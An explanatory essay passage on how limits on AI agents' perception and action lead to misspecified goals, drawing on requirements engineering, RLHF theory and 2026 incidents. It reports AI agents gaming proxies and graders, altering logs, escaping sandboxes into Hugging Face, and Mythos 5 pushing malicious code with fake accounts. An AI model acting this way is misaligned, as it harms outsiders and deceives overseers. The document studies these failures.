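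Every step in this chain is logically correct, but the chain depends on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Letier and van Lamsweerde point out that this assumption is too strong, because an aircraft can *aquaplane* on a wet runway, sliding on a film of water without its wheels turning properly. The autopilot would then follow its rule and leave reverse thrust disabled when the pilots needed it.

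A real accident, though different in its details, shows how this kind of assumption can fail. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. According to the official Polish report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the reversers could deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. The *ground spoilers*, panels on the wings that reduce lift, could also deploy if the wheels on both sides were turning fast enough, but the reversers could not.

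The pilots had banked the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind, so its right gear touched the runway first, 770 metres from the start. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilots had selected full reverse about five seconds earlier and couldn't override the lock, so the aircraft covered roughly 400 metres while they waited for reverse thrust. It then had 1,275 metres of runway left, and aquaplaning weakened the braking.

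The locks worked as designed, but the designers had used the compression of two shock absorbers as the sign that the aircraft had landed. For nine seconds the shock absorbers did not meet that condition, although one of the main gears had already touched down. Still, the crew's decisions deserve more of the blame for the accident than that design choice. The Polish report gives those decisions as the cause, including continuing to land too fast with a tailwind well over the limit when the crew could still have gone around for another attempt. It adds that design features of the aircraft limited their use of the brakes.

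### When one reading can mean three different things

A sensor can measure the right variable and still be too imprecise. Patcas and colleagues describe a converter that turns a voltage m between 0 and 5 volts into a whole number by calculating m × 2⁸ / 5 and rounding down. A perfect converter turns 2.47, 2.49 and 2.51 volts into 126, 127 and 128, but one accurate only to within 0.02 volts can turn all three into 127. If the program must respond differently to each of these voltages, no program can meet the requirement, because any response to 127 will sometimes be wrong. The engineers can buy a better converter or loosen the requirement so that one response is acceptable for all three voltages.

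Patcas and colleagues prove a general two-part condition for whether suitable software exists, provided the requirement is physically possible. First, the sensors must produce a reading in every situation the requirement covers. Second, for every reading, there must be at least one output whose possible effects are all acceptable in every situation that could have produced that reading. Because the second part depends on both the sensors and the actuators, engineers generally can't choose them separately.

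The condition fails for a simplified reactor shutdown system. The system must trip, meaning start a shutdown, when the pressure reaches 2,450 units. It must not be tripped at 2,400 or below, and between those pressures it must keep its current state. The converter can be wrong by up to five units, so a reading of 2,400 could come from a pressure of 2,398 or 2,403. If the system is already tripped, it must cancel the trip at 2,398 but keep it at 2,403, and the software cannot tell which pressure produced the reading. Patcas and colleagues use their condition to work out how much tolerance the requirement needs.

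An older, more lenient condition by Parnas and Madey accepted a system that sometimes produced no result, as long as every result it did produce was acceptable. Patcas and colleagues call this approach "angelic", because it relies on luck, and their own "demonic", because it assumes that anything that can go wrong will. The demonic approach makes sense for a reactor. For a language model, it would probably rule out almost every useful goal, since there is usually some small chance of a bad answer. A shop using one would need to decide how many mistakes it can tolerate, but this mathematics covers only which mistakes are possible, not how often they happen.

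The condition also leads to a different conclusion about the always-on pump. "On" is an acceptable output at every water level, so suitable software exists even if the controller gets no information about the water. Letier and van Lamsweerde would say that the controller can't realise the goal. Each conclusion is correct under its own definition, but a designer who uses Patcas and colleagues' condition must take more care to specify everything the system should do as well as everything it shouldn't.

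### Repairing a goal for the support agent

Suppose the kettle shop tells its agent to close a ticket only when the customer's problem is solved. The shop's map of its agent's perceptual world already showed that the agent can't tell whether a problem is solved, so the goal fails the test of monitorability.

The goal passes the controllability test because it constrains only whether the ticket is closed, and the agent has a tool for closing tickets. If staff can close tickets too, the shop should limit the goal to tickets that the agent closes, since Letier and van Lamsweerde allow each variable only one controller.

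Whether the goal refers to the future depends on what "solved" means. If it means the kettle will never leak again, nobody can know that today. The shop could instead define it to mean that the kettle wasn't leaking when the customer last used it.

Outside conditions can't make the goal impossible, because the agent can always leave a ticket open. The agent also can't postpone the goal indefinitely, because closing one unsolved ticket violates it immediately. But an agent that never closes any tickets satisfies the goal, just as in the example of the always-on pump, and the shop presumably wants solved tickets closed as well. If the shop adds "and close it eventually once the problem is solved", the agent can put that off indefinitely. If the shop instead adds "and close every ticket within 30 days", the goal becomes impossible whenever a problem takes longer than that to solve.

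Letier and van Lamsweerde catalogue *tactics* for repairing goals like this one. They split the ambulance goal among several agents. A control assistant records each incident on a form, the software picks an ambulance using that form and the ambulances' recorded positions, and the crew drives to the scene. The software is responsible only for choosing an ambulance and sending the order in time. Other people and devices have to keep the records accurate, and the service has to keep enough ambulances available.

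The shop can do much the same:

1. It replaces "the problem is solved" with "the customer has said that the problem is solved", which the agent can read in the ticket.
2. It adds a step in which the agent asks the customer, within a day of sending a refund or a replacement.
3. It sets a deadline, so that the agent closes the ticket within a day of a yes.
4. It allows for customers who never reply. After 14 days of silence, the agent closes the ticket as "unconfirmed" instead of "solved".
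5. It adds sensors where it can. A feed from the bank, for example, could show whether a refund arrived without anyone having to ask.

The agent can carry out its share of this. The rest depends on customers being right when they say their problem is solved. A customer might write "all sorted, thanks" when the new kettle arrives, before finding that it leaks too. Customers with working kettles and customers with broken ones can send the same message, just as three different voltages can produce 127. If the shop insists on closing every solved ticket and no unsolved ones, no agent can do that from these messages alone.

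The shop can at least measure how often the assumption holds, perhaps by phoning 100 customers one month after their tickets were closed as solved. If eight of them still have leaking kettles, the shop can decide whether to accept that rate or ask a more specific question, such as whether the customer has boiled water in the new kettle.

The check should be repeated once the agent has been running for a while. Jackson warns that assumptions about the environment have to hold after the machine is installed, and that changes in people's habits can be hard to predict. Customers tired of the agent's messages may learn to say yes to stop the messages. A learned system could also exploit the measure by coaxing customers into saying yes.

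The shop should look for more ways the goal could fail. In an earlier paper, *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier argue that first drafts of goals are usually too ideal. They suggest working out systematically what could prevent each goal or assumption from being true. One of their examples is a journal that wants every review back in four weeks. The request could get lost, the reviewer could have the wrong deadline in mind, or the author's file might not open. They recommend looking for such obstacles early, while the designers can still change who is responsible for what. For the shop, that might mean letting a person handle replies that the agent finds ambiguous.

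We don't have good evidence on how much these methods help. Letier and van Lamsweerde report that they built large diagrams of goals "significantly faster than before" with their tactics, but they give no controlled comparison. They also admit that the tactics still require a lot of creative thinking and domain knowledge, and don't help in choosing between alternative designs.

### Goals in ordinary language

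All of these methods need a list of variables, but most people who give goals to AI agents write a sentence instead. Jackson explains why it is hard to turn a sentence into such a list. Airline staff often talk about flights, but it isn't clear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, or whether two planes that share the passengers of a busy shuttle service are making one flight or two. He recommends building descriptions from terms that people can apply reliably, such as a particular plane taking off or landing at a particular time, and defining other terms from those. Each basic term needs an explicit rule, which he calls a *designation*, for recognising what it refers to.

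"Solved" is at least as vague as "flight". A customer who wanted a new kettle and got a refund might call the problem solved, half solved or not solved at all. Even "landed", which seems simpler, can be ambiguous. People could reasonably disagree about when the Warsaw aircraft landed, because one main gear touched down nine seconds before the other.

Defined terms can hide a gap between records and reality. A warehouse can define its expected stock as everything it has received minus everything it has sent out. This equals the actual stock on the shelves only if nothing has been stolen or lost, which may not be true. Similarly, the shop can record "refund issued" when the customer hasn't received the money.

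Jackson thinks a confusion of this kind contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. An indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator registered only whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that worked the valve. He suggests the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down exactly what "the valve is shut" referred to.

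Jackson could assume that a machine's shared phenomena were clear-cut, like a key press. A language model can read a rambling email and judge whether the customer sounds satisfied, so it can use information that earlier programs couldn't. It can also ask what the shop means by "solved". But its judgement of an email is itself an imprecise sensor, and the shop would have to test how often it is wrong.

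The theorem is also less conclusive when nobody can complete the lists of what an agent monitors and controls. An agent that can run code or write to people may find a way to monitor something its designers thought it couldn't, so a verdict of "can't monitor" may be premature. A favourable verdict is less reassuring too, because it ignores side effects that the goal doesn't mention, such as frozen accounts. A general principle such as "treat customers fairly" gives a designer very little to put on either list.

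Even with complete lists, the theorem proves only that some rule would carry out the goal. Engineers who build a pump controller can write that rule and check the program against it. But nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line, so the shop has to test whether its agent does what the goal requires. Chen and colleagues' blocked tasks showed that an agent can identify an obstacle and still not act on it.

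## How do limits on perception and action lead to wrongly specified goals?

The kettle shop's agent couldn't check whether a problem was solved, so the shop settled for checking whether the customer said it was. Designers frequently make substitutions like this, often without noticing. Limits on perception and action can also lead to wrongly specified goals in less obvious ways. The person who judges the agent's work may see less of it than the agent does. The agent may change things that it doesn't track and the goal doesn't cover. Or the agent may have no legitimate way to do the task and try anyway.

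*Expectation Alignment* (2024) offers a theory that explains many wrongly specified goals. People choose a reward based on how they expect the agent to respond, and they choose badly when they have false beliefs about the agent or can't work out what it will do. If those were the only causes, a better map of the agent would fix most bad goals, but an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 doesn't fit the theory well.

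### Rewarding a measurement

The classic experiments on proxies are by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulations, in which the agents controlled traffic, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or played the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation they wrote down a "true" reward, meaning what a designer would want, and then trained the agent on a flawed proxy instead. They tried nine proxies, which they sorted into three kinds:

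- *Misweighting*: the proxy includes the right things but gives some of them the wrong weight. For example, a traffic agent should keep both commutes and acceleration low, but the proxy penalises acceleration too lightly.
- *Ontological*: the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commute time.
- *Scope*: the proxy covers only part of the world. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

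In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The designers want short commutes but reward the agent for high average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge their cars, which slowed the others slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop their cars so that they never merged. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the passengers on the ramp were stuck, and the average commute became much longer.

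Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as the networks grew. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a particular network size, so a designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Only one of the four misweighted proxies was among these five, compared with three of the four ontological ones and the single proxy with limited scope. These numbers are too small to prove much. A misweighted proxy in the Atari game did not lower the true reward as the networks grew, but it did when Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer.

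They also varied what the agents could perceive and do. The COVID agent sees test results but not the true number of infections. Raising the testing rate gave it a better view of the outbreak, but its proxy reward barely changed and its true reward fell slightly. Letting the traffic agent control acceleration more finely also left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true one. These changes did a little harm because the proxy was still wrong, even though adding a sensor or a finer control is the obvious way to close a gap in what an agent can perceive or do.

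A simple formula in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a mostly accurate reward can mislead. It splits the reward r for an output into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable the output really is, s is an irrelevant feature that people happened to reward, and α is the weight on q. Suppose the kettle shop rewards its agent's replies with α at 0.7, and s measures charm. A blunt reply that deals well with the problem, with q at 0.8 and s at 0.2, scores 0.62. A charming reply that deals with it less well, with q at 0.6 and s at 0.9, scores 0.69. The reward might track quality reasonably well across ordinary replies, but training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, and an agent that can produce a wider range of replies is more likely to find charming ones that don't help.

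Pan and colleagues could calculate the true reward but deliberately trained their agents on a proxy. Their experiments therefore show what a bad proxy does once it is in place, but not that limited perception makes designers choose one. In a real city, designers might have to use a proxy because they have only speed cameras and can't record commute times as easily as a simulator can.

Much more capable models still exploit proxies. OpenAI's technical report on the 2026 Hugging Face incident describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library that it couldn't see, though it could test inputs against the original and compare the results. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the library exactly and earned a reward, so training reinforced the trick. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported finding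 cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

### When the judge sees less than the agent

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people which of its attempts looked better on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. The people wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but they couldn't judge depth from a flat picture.

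In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mention the robot hand and work out the general problem mathematically. They study *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of an agent's attempts, a program learns to predict which attempt they will prefer, and the agent's reward comes from those predictions. Earlier theory assumed that the people see everything that happens, but Lang and colleagues consider the case where they see only part of it.

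In the paper's main example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the person judging it sees only a log. The agent can install the second piece with error messages on, so that any failure shows up in the log, install it with error messages off, or skip it. If the log contains nothing about the second piece, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

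Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 6 points to the person, a skipped one 0, a failure with an error message −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the installation works half the time, installing openly is worth 0.5 points on average and hiding errors is worth 0, so the agent should install openly. But the person can't tell whether a silent log means a skipped installation or a hidden failure. If they think each is equally likely, they value a silent log at −3. Hiding errors then looks to them as if it's worth 1.5 points on average (half of 6 plus half of −3), more than the 0.5 for installing openly. Training on this person's choices teaches the agent to hide its errors. To prevent that, the person would have to be very suspicious, more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

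When Lang and colleagues trained agents on their own version of this example, the agents switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the researchers' formula predicted.

The general result needs only a little algebra. Let G be the true value of what the agent did, and G_obs the value that the person would estimate from what they can see. The person's overestimate is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and their underestimate is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). If J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over everything the agent does, and we average E⁺ and E⁻ in the same way, then

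J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Standard RLHF trains the agent to maximise J_obs, which is how good its work looks. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the result can be worse than a reference agent:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent's work looks better than the reference agent's, and the person overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: the person underestimates the agent's work less, but the work is truly worse.

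Now suppose that the agent whose work looks best isn't truly the best, and that the truly best agent doesn't look best. Compared with the truly best agent, the best-looking one has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Therefore, whenever RLHF goes wrong in this way, E⁺ is higher (deceptive inflation), E⁻ is lower (overjustification), or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees.

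The example of overjustification involves another installation, which produces no message when it succeeds. The agent can print a long log to prove that the installation worked, but the person dislikes reading long logs. If the person is too suspicious when no message appears, the agent learns to print the log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

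The definition of "deceptive" requires only that the person's overestimate grow while the work looks better. It doesn't require intention, so it can apply to the robot hand, although the word is a strong one for a machine that presumably didn't know anyone was watching.

Lang and colleagues prove that working out what the person can see and correcting for it can fail, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the person's beliefs. In the first example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The person's choices therefore reveal only the average value they place on those two outcomes, weighted by how likely they think each is. If they think the two are equally likely, values of 6 and 6 would lead to the same choices as values of −94 for success with messages left on and 106 for success with them switched off. An agent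 trained on the second pair of values would switch the messages off, and further feedback would not correct it.

Let B be the matrix that turns the true values of events, G, into the person's estimates. If B·G′ = 0, then G and G + G′ produce identical feedback. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of all such G′ that rewards for individual states could produce. Ay and Löhr grouped states that an agent can't tell apart, while here the human judge can't tell two outcomes apart.

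Sometimes, as in the example with the long log, the person's choices do contain enough information to work out what they want. Lang and colleagues tried an algorithm that allows for the person's limited view. It found the best behaviour in three of four tests, though they put one of those successes down to luck, while the standard algorithm found it in none. Their algorithm also needs as input what the person believes on seeing each log, which nobody would know exactly for a real person.

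Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which language models developed deceptive behaviour when evaluators had partial information or little time. Lang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover agents that influence people's evidence more directly, for example by telling them that an investment has grown when it hasn't.

OpenAI's review of its own models found that, after getting an answer by cheating, they sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to trick the automated grader. The models described this openly in their written reasoning, so these cases are much closer to ordinary deception than the robot hand was. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to alter the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. It found little evidence that the models tried to fool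 human reviewers.

### Effects that nobody counts

Even when a judge sees all the relevant work, an agent can achieve its goal and still do damage elsewhere. Suppose the kettle shop rewards its agent for closing tickets quickly. Large refunds satisfy customers, so the agent issues more of them. Refunds over £50 also freeze customers' accounts, but the agent doesn't perceive this and the goal doesn't mention it. Nothing discourages the agent from freezing accounts, so it will probably continue until customers complain.

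Sometimes an agent has the information it needs and only its goal is wrong. The traffic agent that stopped its cars received the position and speed of each one, but the proxy gave it no reason to let them merge. Adding "don't freeze accounts" to the shop agent's instructions would correct its goal, but the agent still wouldn't know which refunds cause freezes. If the shop also told it about the £50 threshold, the agent could avoid causing freezes even though it can't perceive them.

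People can also disagree about whether a side effect makes the result a failure. Pan and colleagues trained their COVID agent on public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a worse result because early restrictions may provoke unrest, but a public health official might well have preferred it.

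Real side effects are usually messier than these examples. In July 2026, OpenAI had to take offline a shared internal service that distributed software packages to agents in training and testing. Some of the agents had also begun using it as a message board, and their sustained heavy use made it unavailable late on July 4. The agents were tasked with finding and exploiting flaws in particular software, and no task required them to keep the service running for anyone else. An individual agent probably couldn't tell how close the combined traffic was to overloading it. But the incident wasn't purely an accident, because agents had also taken control of parts of the service without authorisation. These were test agents without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so the outage doesn't show how often agents working for customers cause this kind of damage.

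### Tasks with no legitimate solution

A few days later, agents in the same kind of test caused a much more serious incident. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it didn't intend to release could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access, but they got around the controls, searched online for solutions to their tasks and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

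The test's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, in many attempts. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

That is strong evidence that tasks beyond an agent's means played a part, although it doesn't show that all 198 are impossible. Hard tasks also take longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work. Some of the association may therefore be due to longer working time rather than impossibility.

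Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a simulated social media site. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine, gained administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. When a designer sets a task that the intended tools can't complete, the agent is more likely to look for other means. If it finds some that work, it learns from the reward to look for them again. In one training run that contributed to the research model, this kind of probing became more common over time.

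The agent couldn't control the update time through the tools it was meant to use, so the goal failed the last section's test of controllability. But the agent could affect more than its interface was meant to allow, and it achieved the goal anyway, so a designer who looked only at the results would have seen a success.

Lack of means doesn't fully explain the Hugging Face incident either. An agent that can't finish a task can stop and report the problem. Many agents continue with infeasible tasks, but few break into another company. Chen and colleagues report that one agent in this incident acknowledged that a proposed use of exposed login credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

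OpenAI later reran the test with the harness and instructions from its products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level, though the tasks were presumably no easier. If this result holds up, impossible tasks created the pressure, but the instructions and the rest of the harness largely determined how the agents responded to it.

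### Would the facts have stopped Mythos 5?

Some incidents in 2026 involved a false belief about what the agent could affect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

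In July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. Unlike in Anthropic's four cases, AISI had turned on internet access deliberately, with the models' cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions against outsiders. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

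According to Cyber Daily, AISI thinks the models turned to more creative and transgressive methods because it had misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution. But Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some cases an agent went straight to a harmful method even though it had instructions for the intended one.

Another possibility is that Mythos 5 didn't know the maintainer was real. It had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, according to Axios, AISI still wasn't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. If this explanation were right, the attack would be a failure to perceive the difference between a real person and a simulated one, and telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

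Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this directly at AISI. They took the transcript from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had the harness compact it into a summary, as it had done during the original run. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no access to the real internet. They ran this 25 times for each number of clarifications they tried.

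Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared a further one in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. In separate runs, the researchers questioned it directly instead of letting it carry on. Once it had about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task.

In the kettle shop's paired-state test, this pattern would mean that the agent received the information but did not act on it. Here, the model's answers to the direct questions also show that it could interpret the information correctly.

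An explicit instruction not to attack made a much larger difference. When the researchers kept the 16 clarifications and added a section with this instruction, the model attacked in only three of 25 runs, though even three attacks after a direct prohibition is alarming. Testers would normally put such a rule in the prompt rather than in a summary, where the model might give it less weight. AISI hadn't given instructions against manipulating people in the original test. It said of models with alignment training, "Previously, it was not clear that such instructions were necessary."

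Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in *motivated reasoning*, meaning that its reading of the evidence was biased toward the conclusion that would let it continue the task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also have such files. In 12%, it treated the date being in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, though Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

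The one-sidedness is suggestive, but it may partly reflect how the researchers looked for bad arguments. The maintainer was real, so they would be less likely to notice a bad argument for that conclusion. Mythos 5 had also been working on a simulated network, which gave it some reason to expect simulated people. Neither point explains why it kept attacking in situations where it usually answered that the victim was real.

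Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven models the researchers compared often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

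They also built 100 simulated scenarios with similar temptations. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six models in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, its written reasoning mainly cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. The same was true of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so their low attack rates are not very reassuring. A larger effector world might have raised them. Most of the other models mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

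The GPT-6 Astra figure is hard to interpret because the model's reasoning in 89% of runs stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. AISI's data isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

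Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded the model had engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty. This conclusion is more believable because Anthropic could have blamed a simple misunderstanding, which would have been more flattering.

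### What a map would have prevented

To find the flaw in the traffic agent's goal, the designers needed to examine the measurement, average speed, and ask how it could rise while commutes got longer. Mapping what the agent could perceive and affect would not have revealed the flaw, because the agent already received the position and speed of the cars it stopped.

The robot hand and the hidden installation errors would have been much easier to catch, but only if someone had mapped what the human judge could see. That person could have listed pairs of outcomes that look the same on the video or in the log, then added a second camera or stopped the agent from switching off error messages. This probably takes the least effort of any use of mapping in these cases. The frozen accounts are also easy to find by comparing two copies of the shop's systems, if someone thinks to check the accounts.

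Checking an agent's tools in advance would reveal some impossible tasks but not others. It would have shown that the social media interface couldn't set a post's time. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every one can be solved as intended. Such a check wouldn't have identified the impossible tasks among the 198 that no model had solved, because the test is meant to determine whether a particular flaw can be exploited. And the agents escaped through flaws in the package service that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so those flaws wouldn't have appeared on any map of what the agents could reach.

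Mythos 5's attack is the clearest case that better information would not have prevented, because the model had the facts and could state them when asked. AISI could still have used a map of what the model could reach, but mainly to decide whether to connect the model to the internet.

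## What happens when the agent's concepts differ from human ones?

When questioned, Mythos 5 at least used the same concepts as its testers. Another agent could have all the facts and group them differently from people. Suppose the kettle shop lifts every limit on what its support agent can find out and puts a camera in each customer's kitchen. The agent learns what "solved" means from old tickets that staff have marked. It might learn to pick out kettles that no longer leak, or customers who are no longer annoyed. If the two always went together in the old tickets, no one can tell from them which one the agent learned. The difference matters when a customer gives up and buys a kettle elsewhere, because the customer is no longer annoyed but the old kettle still leaks. More cameras wouldn't help, because the agent can already see the leak.

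A model's *ontology* is the set of things and kinds into which it divides the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when an agent's concepts differ from those of the people who set its goal. Ay and Löhr's classes identify which states an agent can tell apart, but not which of the possible groupings of those states it will act on.

### When an agent replaces its model of the world

An agent can even adopt an ontology that conflicts with its earlier one. De Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the goal no longer determines which states are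 good.

Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about what happens in the world. Sensory inputs are only a proxy for that, and the agent may manipulate them.

He proposes translating the goal instead. The agent's *utility function* U gives each state of the old model, O₀, a number for how good it is. He looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model, O₁, and returns probabilities over the states of O₀. The agent can then score a new state by translating it into old ones and averaging their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. He writes this as U ∘ φ.

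To find φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, and requires that each model be able to stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there what an action will do and translating the result back should give the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. If Tˣ is the table of what action x does and A is the table of what the sensors show, he chooses the two maps to make this sum as small as possible:

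Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. (The sensor terms here follow his explanation. His printed formula has extra matrices in them, whose sizes don't fit together.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found several ways to match the new cells to the old ones. In the best one, the new end cells matched the old end cells, and the new second and fourth cells matched the old second and third. The new middle cell matched the old second cell with probability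 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496. So the right end of the longer corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

The example is easy, though, because the agent can see the right end in both models. Suppose its goal had been to stay in the left half of the corridor, the first two of the four cells. The same map would give the new middle cell a utility of about 0.5, even though nobody decided that the cell is half good.

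The translation also loses more information than he suggests. He considers a state almost unchanged after a round trip between the models, but a state that starts in the middle of the five cells has only a 28% chance of being there after a trip to the old model and back.

He also acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large models. It assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so it doesn't cover an agent that gets a new tool. He presented it as a way to open the question for other researchers.

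### Finding a diamond in a model that predicts pictures

De Blanc assumed that people could read the old model because they wrote it, but they can't simply read a model that an agent has learned from experience. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, from a wiki on AI alignment, explains the difficulty with an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power and the single goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

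AIXI is a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. It considers every computer program that might be turning its actions into its sensory inputs and gives most weight to the programs that predict those inputs best. If its only sensor is a webcam, each program's output is a predicted picture, so its designers know what the output means and can write a goal about pictures. But an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds can achieve it by taking control of the webcam and showing it pictures of diamonds.

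To reward diamonds instead, the designers would have to find where the program represents them. The best program may well model every atom in the room, but it got its weight by predicting pictures. It can do that with a model in any format, so no part of it has to be labelled "diamond". Language models pose a similar problem. They learn to predict text, and whatever they use to represent a solved ticket isn't labelled either.

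Designers could require the agent to model the world in a fixed format, but that format may not fit the real universe. Suppose they know about atoms but not what is inside them, and let the agent consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. The agent's model represents each carbon atom as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, so a program can count the 6s bonded to four other 6s. Real atoms have parts, but the agent can't consider any hypothesis about protons. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms that simulates quantum physics and controls its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer. According to Arbital, though, it isn't obvious what this agent would do in practice.

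A person who learned about protons would redefine carbon as any atom with six protons. But redefining a concept can involve a choice. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same chemical bonds, so the agent has to decide whether to count it as carbon. People have the same trouble with chimpanzees, which have some, but not all, of the abilities that make people value one another. People could agree on all the facts about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about whether a chimpanzee is a person.

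An unsure agent could ask its programmers, but this works only if it can still identify them. If it had learned that programmers are made of indivisible atoms, it would have the diamond problem again.

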